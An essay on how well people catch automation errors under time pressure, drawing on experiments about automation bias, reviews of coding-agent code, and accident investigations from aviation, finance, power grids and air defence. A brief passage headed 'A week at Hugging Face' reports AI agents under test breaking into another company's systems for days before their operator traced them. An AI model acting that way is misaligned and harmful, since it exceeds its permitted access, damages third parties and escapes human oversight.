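Better displays address the weak feedback that Sarter and Woods identified. In 1999, Aaron Sklar and Sarter tested wrist vibrations as a signal that the automation had changed mode. In a simulated flight, participants who received the vibrations noticed more of the unexpected changes, and noticed them sooner, than those who had only the usual visual indication. Faster detection could leave pilots more time to respond, but they still have to know what the new mode will do. It would take a further test to show whether better detection helps more flights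 recover.

### Height as a time budget

Söffker and Shyshova varied the time available and found only a modest benefit from a few extra seconds. When people checked the AI's answers, the error rate fell from 22 percent with a 6-second limit to 19 percent with 8 seconds and 18 percent with 10. People working alone made errors in 20 percent of cases with 5 seconds and 15 percent with 6 or 8 seconds, but 38 percent with 10. Söffker and Shyshova suggest that too much time can also reduce performance. Without a replication, it is hard to attribute that jump to two extra seconds, especially since people who worked with the AI did no worse with 10 seconds than with 8.

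The cockpit experiments did not systematically vary the time available while keeping the emergency the same. For a stall, researchers could do this by starting it at different heights. Nearly all pilots would recover from high up, as they did in Landman and colleagues' experiment, and none could recover very close to the ground. At some height in between, warned pilots would recover but surprised pilots would not. The difference between the minimum times the two groups need would show how many extra seconds surprised pilots require.

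The same method could show when pausing to think helps. Pilots call deliberately slowing down before they act "winding the clock". A ten-second pause may prevent a wrong response when there are two minutes left, but it could use up the whole margin in a stall near the ground. Experiments that allow only one amount of time cannot show at what point the pause stops helping.

The harm from a delay also depends on the emergency. An aircraft that turns back towards the start of its approach may only arrive late, but one that stays in a stall will crash.

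## Experiments on checking machine decisions against a deadline

A person who reviews a machine's recommendations is prompted for each decision, whereas a driver or a pilot has to notice that one is due. The reviewer only has to judge whether each recommendation is right, then accept or reject it. Researchers can count the wrong recommendations she rejects, and they can shorten the time limit without changing the cases. Even so, they have reported conflicting results on the effect of a deadline.

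### Ten seconds for each image

In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts do a routine task, estimating what percentage of the cells in images of stained tissue belonged to a tumour. The estimate matters because some genetic tests are reliable only if the sample contains enough tumour cells, and for one common test the threshold is 25 percent. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, assessed the same images with an AI system's estimate on the screen. For half of the images in each round, a countdown gave them 10 seconds.

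The AI was a real model that was very accurate on about half of the images and much less accurate on the rest. Rosbach and colleagues counted a case of automation bias when an expert working alone had put an image on the right side of the 25 percent threshold, but then put it on the wrong side after the AI did. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent, with 19 cases in the 280 estimates made under the countdown and 19 in the 280 made without it.

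The countdown may have made these mistakes larger. When experts adopted wrong advice, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. But each average comes from only 19 widely scattered cases. If we treat the cases as independent, the difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could be due to chance. Although the counts were equal, the true rates of these mistakes could also differ by about 4 percentage points in either direction.

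The 7 percent is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. Rosbach and colleagues don't report how often the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold, so we cannot calculate what share of its errors the experts caught. The AI may also not have caused some of the 38 changes. An expert who wrote 27 percent the first time might write 23 percent two weeks later without any advice, and the experiment had no group that made both estimates without the AI.

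Whether the AI helped depends on the measure. It cut the error of the average estimate from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But experts were wrong in 38 of the 67 cases where they crossed the threshold to agree with the AI.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* compares two ways of presenting AI advice. Online volunteers played doctors choosing medicines for sick aliens, each with its own symptoms and rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, a valid but inferior one 0.5, and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent, so a volunteer who always followed it would have averaged 0.70.

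The first experiment had 159 participants. One group saw the AI's advice together with the question. Another group answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. In alternate five-minute blocks, a timer put participants under pressure by counting down from 60 seconds for each alien and turning red at zero, but they could still answer after that.

| Form of help | Timer | Time per alien | Average score | Bad advice rejected |
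|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 63 s | 0.58 | – |
| | On | 41 s | 0.59 | – |
| Advice with the question | Off | 48 s | 0.74 | 49% |
| | On | 39 s | 0.72 | 44% |
| Advice after own answer | Off | 65 s | 0.75 | 63% |
| | On | 56 s | 0.75 | 58% |

"Bad advice" in the table includes both inferior and wrong medicines. A participant who rejected it gave a different answer, though not necessarily the best one.

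Participants caught roughly half of the bad advice, but their review raised the score by only 0.02 to 0.05 above what the AI would have achieved alone. They must therefore have replaced good advice with worse answers often enough to lose much of what they gained. Participants who answered before seeing the advice caught more errors but worked more slowly. At the speeds measured with the timer on, someone who saw the advice at once would treat about 92 aliens in an hour and score 66 points, while someone who answered first would treat 64 and score 48. If patients are waiting, the faster arrangement may do more good even though it lets more bad advice through, unless a wrong medicine is much worse than a delay.

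With the timer, both groups rejected bad advice less often, by about 5 percentage points, but for those who saw the advice with the question, this difference could easily be due to chance. Participants kept hurrying after the timer was off, which may have hidden a larger effect, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 316 participants each worked for 20 minutes either with the timer or without it. This time, people who saw the advice with the question accepted significantly more bad advice when the timer was running. They also answered faster than those who gave their own answer first, with similar accuracy. Without the timer, the forms of help did not differ significantly.

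Some people accepted bad advice far more readily than others, and those who did so in the first half of the session tended to continue in the second. Another group received a random mix of no advice, early advice and late advice. In that group, the half who relied least on the AI did better than both the AI alone and people without help, while the other half did not. An effect curve for the average reviewer can therefore hide the difference between reviewers who improve results and those who don't.

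### Why hurry has different effects

In an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft (2024), participants had either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) report in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* that these participants detected fewer of the automation's errors with the shorter limit, but they do not give the size of the drop. The result agrees with the second alien experiment but not with the equal counts among the pathologists.

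The results may differ because the studies counted different things. Rosbach and colleagues counted only experts who first answered correctly on their own and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The alien experiments counted everyone who agreed with bad advice, including people who would have chosen the same medicine anyway. If time pressure makes people worse at the task itself, the second count rises even if they trust the machine no more than before. The first count may fall, because fewer people start with a correct answer that they could abandon.

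Whether an estimate crosses a threshold is also a crude measure of the AI's influence. Across all images, the pathologists moved roughly 55 percent of the way from their own estimate to the AI's figure with the countdown and 49 percent without it, a statistically significant difference. They relied on the AI more when they had to hurry, but not enough to change which side of the threshold they chose.

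The tasks also differ in how long they normally take. Pathologists usually estimate tumour cells at a glance, so a 10-second limit barely constrains them. Participants took about a minute to work out each alien without help, so those in a hurry had a strong reason to skip the reasoning and accept the AI's answer.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Rosbach and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people rely less on a system when time is short, while Salatino and colleagues emphasise that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. These conclusions are based on different measures and can both be true, since someone in a hurry may reject more good advice and still accept a lot of bad advice.

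People may also ask a machine for help more often when they are short of time. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students, spend five minutes matching missiles to missions. In one version, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes. The odds of using the planning software were about twice as high in this version, and performance did not change significantly. But participants had to plan the strike again after the new orders, so they may have wanted help because they had more work rather than because the deadline was closer.

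Relying on the software made sense because its plans always met the firm requirements, though they were seldom the best possible. In the version with new orders, the highest scorer took the software's plan and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles. Others said afterwards that they should have used the software but had been under too much pressure to think of it.

### When the evidence is ambiguous

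In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) report two laboratory experiments that varied the quality of the information but gave participants plenty of time. They tested whether their model correctly predicts the human share, which is the part of the variation in the result that the machine does not determine.

In the first experiment, 60 students inspected products for a fictional factory. Each product appeared as a rectangle. Forty percent were defective, and these tended to be longer. The student had up to 30 seconds to accept or reject each product, with a red or green light showing the machine's classification. For half of the students, the lengths of good and defective products overlapped heavily, which gave these students a detection sensitivity of 1. For the other half, the difference was clearer and the sensitivity was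 2.3. Every student worked with two machines, one with a sensitivity of 1 and one with a sensitivity of 2.3.

The table converts the sensitivities to error rates, assuming that neither the person nor the machine is biased towards accepting or rejecting. The first column gives the lowest error rate each group could achieve alone with the rectangles they saw. The last column gives the students' own ratings, from 1 to 7, of how much they contributed.

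| Person alone | Machine alone | Together | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% wrong | 31% wrong | 29% wrong | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 31% wrong | 13% wrong | 16% wrong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 13% wrong | 31% wrong | 15% wrong | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 13% wrong | 13% wrong | 10% wrong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

With the better machine, students with clear evidence improved the result, but students with ambiguous evidence made it worse. The second group would have done better if they had followed the machine's light every time. Their share of influence over the result was nearly four times the optimal share under the model.

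We can estimate how many of the students' overrides were right from the thresholds Douer and Meyer measured. The students with ambiguous evidence went against the light too readily. Out of 1,000 products, the better machine gets about 125 wrong. If the students with ambiguous evidence applied their thresholds consistently, they would correct about 39 of these errors and reverse about 58 correct decisions. Students with clear evidence would correct about 91 errors and reverse about 39 correct decisions. Real students were less consistent, and the error rates in the table suggest that both groups did somewhat worse than these estimates.

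Both groups rated the better machine well above the weaker one, so the students who overrode it too often did recognize its quality. Douer and Meyer conclude that these students overestimated their own ability in comparison. Their sense of how much they had contributed was still quite accurate, since the four ratings of felt contribution fall in the same order as the measured shares. A person can therefore know roughly how much influence she has without knowing whether it helps.

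Students also thought another person would be less responsible when using the better machine than when using the weaker one. The managers at the cheese factory, by contrast, blamed an operator for obeying a system that was almost always right. But the managers were judging a particular loss of milk, whereas the students had no specific accident in front of them.

The second experiment varied how reliable each of the machine's lights was. Thirty students, all given ambiguous evidence, used two machines, both with a sensitivity of 2.3. One balanced its two kinds of error, as before. The other was so cautious that it flagged 99.6 percent of defective products and 65 percent of good ones. Its green light was right 99 percent of the time, but its red light was right only 51 percent of the time. The model predicts that the human share should rise from 12 percent with the balanced machine to 73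 percent with the cautious one, because the cautious machine's red light gives students little idea whether a product is defective. Across the two experiments, the model's predictions correlated strongly with the students' measured shares and with what they felt.

Displaying the machine's confidence in each case similarly helps the reviewer see which recommendations deserve her time, but the displayed confidence has to be accurate. Suppose it is 90 percent, both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, and the reviewer takes the figure at face value. She should then override only if her own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than nine to one. In Douer and Meyer's model, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 1 would see evidence that strong in only about 4 percent of the cases where the machine is wrong, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 in about 58 percent.

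If the machine is right only half the time when it claims 90 percent, the first reviewer could have caught 69 percent of its errors by relying only on her own reading. An overconfident machine therefore prevents most correct overrides by people with ambiguous evidence, even if they reason perfectly. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and the students' behaviour suggests that real reviewers would override more often than it implies.

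### What higher stakes do

There is much less evidence on the effect of stakes. Several of these experiments paid people for good performance, but none varied the consequences of a mistake while keeping everything else the same.

The rewards were also small. Douer and Meyer's students lost two points for accepting a defective product and one for rejecting a good one, and their points improved their chances in a draw for 100 shekels, about $29. With 15 students in each draw, the average student could expect to win less than 7 shekels. Boussemart and colleagues gave a $60 voucher to the best performer, and the alien experiments gave $3 to the best participant in each condition. Paying only the winner may encourage gambling, because a careful person who comes second gets nothing. Rosbach and colleagues did not pay their pathologists, and they warn that the pathologists may have taken less care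 than they would with a real patient.

In Douer and Meyer's second experiment, the two machines' thresholds reflected different stakes. The cautious machine's threshold would suit a factory where missing a defect costs 50 times as much as a needless rejection. Under the students' scoring, missing a defect lost them only one and a half times as many points as a needless rejection, counting the point they could have earned. But the students' payoffs stayed fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether people check more carefully when they have more to lose.

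Salatino and colleagues used a more serious scenario, in which 36 cadets and officers at a Belgian military academy decided whether to launch simulated drone strikes. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds for each decision, with or without an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96 percent of cases where an attack was clearly justified and in 2 percent where it was clearly wrong. In dilemmas, where attacking endangered civilians or infrastructure and holding back could endanger allied troops, they attacked 60 percent of the time. Salatino and colleagues report an effect on the decisions only for the type of case.

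Time and advice did affect how responsible the participants felt. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15 seconds, and 69 with the AI's recommendation and 75 without it. A person can feel slightly less responsible and still make the same choice, so the effect of the deadline is not enough to support the idea that time pressure may lead people to rely too much on automation, as Salatino and colleagues interpret it. The dilemmas had no agreed right answer, so there were no errors to catch. They were also more serious and more ambiguous than the other cases, so the experiment can't separate the effects of stakes and uncertainty.

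### Checking a coding agent

Coding agents are AI systems that write and change software with little help. People who review the agents' work often have minutes instead of seconds, but they may have to find a mistake in a long piece of code that appears to work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked less when they were in a hurry or the work mattered little. The researchers then tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing draws attention to them.

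Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each completed six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained a planted fault in the other four. In two of the faulty tasks, the automatic checks failed and a comment pointed to the problem. In the other two, the code passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement, a fault that Dissanayake and colleagues call a silent defect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and move on when they chose.

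Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result, or 39 percent. The agent alone would have delivered all 71, so their review helped. But most of the defects still got through, even though participants had no deadline and the agent began with faulty code in two thirds of the tasks, which should have made them suspicious. The share fixed ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another.

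Participants who missed a defect seldom suspected it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants who fixed the defect were only slightly more confident, so an employer could not use a reviewer's confidence to decide which code to review again.

People's ratings of their own thoroughness were a better guide to whether they had caught a defect, at least when comparing one person's work on different tasks. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, on the same scale, for the task in which they caught the defect.

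Programming skill seems to have helped. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, but the sample included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no clear difference. This fits Douer and Meyer's finding that the value of people's corrections depends on how well they can judge the case themselves.

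A visible failure may make people more careful for a short while. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the numbers are small, and the 11 cases came from just six people. Participants also improved from 28 percent in the first three tasks to 51 percent in the last three. They had seen how their earlier solutions performed, so practice and feedback may both have contributed.

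Outside the laboratory, people may check an agent's actions less closely than the code it writes. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code still often approved some type of agent action without close review.

Participants in the experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes repairing the code after finding the fault, and people who noticed something odd had a reason to stay, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped participants fix the defects they missed. To find out how much extra time helps, researchers would have to assign different time limits at random. Participants also spent a smaller share of their time typing when they succeeded,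 probably because they were reading and thinking, so keystroke counts would be a poor measure of how well a reviewer checks.

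## Accident investigations and the last moment at which people could help

Unlike volunteers in an experiment, people in accidents have lives or money at stake and seldom expect trouble. But nobody controls the conditions of an accident, so investigators have to work out afterwards whether anyone could have changed the outcome, and until when.

### How investigators find that moment

Investigators begin by building a timeline from records such as an airliner's sensor readings and control movements, an exchange's order log, or a grid operator's log of voltages and switching. After mainland Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, a panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, analysed more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. The panel published a reconstruction of events in October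 2025 and only then turned to causes, according to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*. Separating the two steps makes it harder for investigators to fit the chronology to a theory they favour.

Records can be too coarse to show the last moment at which a person could have helped. In one of the two crashes in the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the car's forward camera kept one image per second, so at 72 mph the car moved 32 metres between images.

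Investigators then judge when the outcome became unavoidable. For a car, this depends largely on braking distance, as it did in Tempe. For a power grid, engineers can simulate the event with one condition changed. Investigators can also look for someone who faced the same problem and avoided the outcome.

These methods identify the last moment at which some action would have worked. That can be much later than the last moment at which a person had a reason to act, if the right action is a strange one. It can also be much earlier, for example if the remedy takes an hour and the first warning comes a minute before the accident. The table gives local times for the main cases, ordered from least time available to most. The times given for the last useful moment are partly judgements.

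| Case | First usable sign | First human action | Last useful moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford crashes, 2024 | Stopped vehicle comes into view | None recorded | Seconds before impact | Three deaths in two crashes |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Computer reports a missile | Firing, within about a minute | The launch | Two deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 2019 | Stall warning just after take-off | Partly countering the first nose-down movement | Probably the last half-minute | 157 deaths |
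| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Stall warning during take-off | Countering the first nose-down movement | Before the last few nose-down movements | 189 deaths |
| Flash crash, 2010 | Heavy selling from 2:32 pm | None that stopped the fall | Before the automatic pause at 2:45:28 pm | Futures recover within minutes |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | Oscillations from 12:03 pm, rising voltage from 12:32:00 | Cutting exports and reconnecting lines | Probably before 12:32:57 | More than 50 million people lose power |
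| Knight Capital, 2012 | Emails at 8:01 am, wrong orders from 9:30 | Removing software that worked | None: each minute saved would have cut the loss | $460 million lost |

### Two cars that never braked

Ford's BlueCruise steers the car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road with her hands off the wheel. Two Ford cars using it at night ran into stationary vehicles, one in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 at about 75 mph and the other in Philadelphia eight days later at about 72 mph. In both crashes, the NTSB found no braking or steering by the driver or the car before impact.

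In both cases, the car just ahead had avoided the stopped vehicles. In San Antonio it changed lanes quickly, and in Philadelphia it swerved around them before its driver lost control and hit the roadside barriers. This suggests that an attentive driver could have done something, although the Ford drivers may have had less time if the car ahead blocked their view, as the lead vehicle did in Volvo's test-track experiments.

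The NTSB found that the San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's touchscreen and relied too much on the automation. In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired, speeding and probably using her phone. Ford's driver-monitoring camera was a weak safeguard in both cases. A brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, and the camera could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in line with the road. Automatic emergency braking probably didn't help either, since it likely couldn't handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed in the dark. Skores's *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* reports Ford's response that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise.

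In Philadelphia, where the limit was 45 mph, speeding had already taken away much of the driver's time to react. Suppose a driver sees a stopped car 100 metres ahead and can slow by 7 metres per second every second. At 72 mph she needs about 75 metres to stop, so she has 0.8 seconds to begin braking. At 45 mph she needs 29 metres and has 3.5 seconds. With takeover times typical of simulator experiments (a median of 2.4 seconds and s = 0.48), about 1 percent of drivers would brake in time at the higher speed and 79 percent at the lower one. Limiting the speed at which BlueCruise could operate might therefore have improved the driver's chance of preventing the crash more than a better alarm would have.

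### The five-second pause

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by more than 5 percent within minutes and then largely recovered. Two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). According to WatersTechnology's summary, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, they concluded that the trigger was one trader's sale of 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. The trader used a program that sold 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold more when falling prices led others to trade more.

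The program began at 2:32 pm New York time and had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:45:28, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second. The exchange's software then stopped matching orders for five seconds, but traders could still add, change and cancel most types of orders. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price rose more than 40 points in three minutes.

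These prices and times come from Duffy (2010), *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*. Duffy headed the company that owned the exchange, and he credited the pause with helping the recovery. He pointed out that individual shares, which had no such mechanism, kept falling for minutes. The comparison supports him, but he had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and many of those shares traded much more thinly. In his chronology, buyers returned at the bottom of the fall, apparently just before the pause, so prices might have recovered somewhat without it.

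No person could have intervened in that half-second. But the selling had been going on for 13 minutes, and the firm behind it could have switched off its program at any point. The program kept selling until 2:51, after the market had turned. The firm had 13 minutes to act because it could see its own orders, while outside traders, who could see only a falling price, had half a second.

CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes new rules, introduced after the crash, under which exchanges stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 percent within five minutes. The halt is automatic and gives people enough time to check whether something has gone wrong.

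### Ninety seconds on the Iberian grid

The final stage of the April 2025 blackout was also too fast for anyone to respond, but this time the automatic defences failed as well. Voltage on a grid rises when generators and other equipment absorb too little reactive power, the part of the power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Operators can lower the voltage by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, and in Spain they did this by hand.

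In the half hour before the collapse, power swung back and forth across the grid in two episodes, from 12:03 to 12:08 pm and from 12:19 to 12:22. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, operators in Spain and France damped these oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines absorb less reactive power. The operators had disconnected some reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, identifies this overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage as the direct cause of the collapse.

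By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and voltages were below 420 kilovolts, within the normal range, but the voltages then began to climb. At 12:32:57, protective equipment disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Each power station that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more stations disconnected. At 12:33:19, 22 seconds after the first large loss, the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's.

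About 58 percent of the capacity of Spain's shunt reactors was connected at 12:32. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the operators could not connect the rest in time because they needed time to process each manual switching action. pv magazine adds that they had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the grid needed and what generators were supplying. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This does not establish that a faster operator would have prevented it with the existing reactors.

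Some remedies were far too slow. Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025) reports that in the half-hour before the outage, the Spanish operator asked for lower flows to Portugal and for another thermal power station. The Portuguese operator agreed to reduce the flows, but not before 12:45, and the quickest power station needed about 90 minutes to warm up. To have it running by 12:33, the Spanish operator would have needed to request it at about 11:03, an hour before the first oscillation.

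Automation can replace a person who is too slow only if its designers have anticipated the failure. The automatic defence plans in both countries worked as designed, but engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation, in which disconnecting customers restores the balance, and they could not stop a cascade driven by high voltage. The panel wants operators to automate the reactors and to update the defence plans for this kind of failure. In the flash crash, by contrast, the exchange had foreseen a chain of automatic sell orders and built its pause for that case.

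### When waiting would have helped

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the descending aircraft as a radar-homing missile. The battery also got no valid reply from the Tornado's identification equipment.

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The inquiry found that they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

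The crew acted within the time available, but the useful intervention was to hold fire, which did not require identifying the object. If the object had been a missile aimed at their radar, however, waiting could have killed them. The right rule depends on how many of the objects in the sky are hostile, and during the invasion almost all of them were friendly. In 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force concluded that the Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

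On 2 April 2003, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). In his account, the battery's computer reported an incoming ballistic missile while the system was in automatic firing mode with its launchers on standby. An officer then ordered the crew to make the launchers ready, intending this as a preparation, but the order in effect approved a launch and the system fired.

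### Pilots who kept correcting the aircraft

MCAS, the software behind the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, lowered the nose when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. It relied on one sensor at a time, and on both flights that sensor was wrong. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compares what the crews did with what Boeing had assumed they would do.

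On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake during take-off to warn of a stall, and his airspeed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for 10 seconds to push the nose down. The pilots countered it with the trim switches on their control wheels. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS pushed the nose down again. It paused while the flaps were out, then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered every movement, but the last few only partly, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

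Each correction was prompt and in the right direction, but it left MCAS running. To stop it, the crew needed to use a pair of cutout switches that disconnected the electric motor driving the stabiliser. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, in March 2019, appear to have used them after the second nose-down movement. By then the stabiliser was so far out of position that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The recorder shows two brief electric trim movements about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS acted again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived.

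Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement and act at once. It tested this by moving the stabiliser in a simulator, but did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the test pilots faced none of the other warnings. Partly on that basis, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Pilots were usually assumed to respond to such failures in about four seconds.

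The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alarms a fault can set off when they estimate how pilots will respond. The recommendation is consistent with the simulator experiments, in which pilots handled familiar emergencies perfectly but struggled when the same emergencies took unfamiliar forms. As with Uber's delayed braking, the engineers had based part of the design on their estimate of the human response, so an error in that estimate made the aircraft less safe before any pilot flew it.

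### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Before trading opened on 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent out its orders but missed the eighth. That server still held old code that the new orders reactivated, and when the market opened at 9:30 am it began to send out large numbers of unwanted orders. It had only 212 customer orders to fill, but in about 45 minutes Knight traded more than 397 million shares, and it lost over $460 million.

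According to the SEC's 2013 order against Knight, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, starting at 8:01 am. The emails were not designed as alarms, and staff did not generally read them. If they count as the first usable sign, Knight had almost an hour and a half to act before the market opened. Once the trouble was obvious, staff tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers still had the old code, so they began to produce unwanted orders too.

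The firm had no written procedure for such an event. Unlike a driver with three seconds, its staff had time to reason about the cause and try remedies, but one remedy was based on a wrong diagnosis and made things worse. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it built up evenly, disconnecting all the servers after 10 minutes would have prevented about three quarters of it, even if nobody understood the fault.

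### A week at Hugging Face

AI agents can act for days before anyone traces what they are doing. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. The attack had ended a week earlier, so OpenAI could only limit what the agents did next.

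### Interventions that were fast enough

In October 2025, an AI system that looks for guns in camera footage flagged a student holding a bag of crisps at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland. School officials looked at the footage, recognised the bag and cancelled the alert within about two minutes. About 15 minutes after the alert, the principal saw it, missed the cancellation and texted a police officer assigned to the school to send for police. Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* recounts this from a report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education. Students suing the school system say that at least six patrol cars came and that officers, some with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched them.

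The first reviewers made the right decision with about 13 minutes to spare, so this case would have counted as a corrected error in a test of the reviewers alone. But the cancellation reached the principal as one more text message, and nothing in the process prevented her from acting on the original alert. She apparently had no training on the system. More than 99 percent of its alerts in the school district were false, so cancellations were routine, and a procedure that allowed a cancelled alert to lead to a police call was likely to produce one eventually.

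A person can also override automation and make the outcome worse. After a fatal crash in Texas in 2026, NTSB investigators found that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's Full Self-Driving system by pressing the accelerator. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reported that the US road-safety regulator was also investigating. The finding establishes that the driver was controlling the car's speed, but estimating the effect of the driver's intervention would also require knowing what the software would have done, which the finding does not establish.

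People who approve the same prompt many times can stop considering what they are approving. In Military Times, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, describes the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. It often stopped with an obscure error message, and the operator pressed a key to continue. Operators became so used to this that they stopped treating the messages as warnings, and one restarted the machine several times while it was giving a patient repeated overdoses. Six patients received overdoses, and three of them died. Dickerson concludes that an illusion of oversight is worse than none. The Therac-25 supports his point that a confirmation key is a poor safeguard, but he would need to compare the machine with one that continued by itself to show that the key was worse than nothing.

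### Two rescues

The day before Lion Air 610 crashed, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. The sensors disagreed by the same 20 degrees, the control column shook for the whole flight, and MCAS kept lowering the nose. After countering it several times, the pilots noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost immediately and turned it off again. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and completed the flight.

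This is as close to a controlled comparison as accident records come. It shows that a crew could survive the fault, but not that any competent crew should have. According to Indonesia's final accident report, a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew that landed safely, so they had an extra person with time to think. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude warnings and a warning light, but the NTSB's account does not list the stabiliser among the problems he reported. The crew's intervention saved their own flight, but the next crew took off with the same fault.

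In October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air-data units began to send false readings. About two minutes later, the flight computers reacted to these readings by pitching the nose down sharply. The captain pulled back on his sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond at first. It lost 650 feet before he regained control. Less than three minutes later it dived again, less steeply, and the crew recovered. They landed at the nearest suitable airport about 50 minutes after the first dive.

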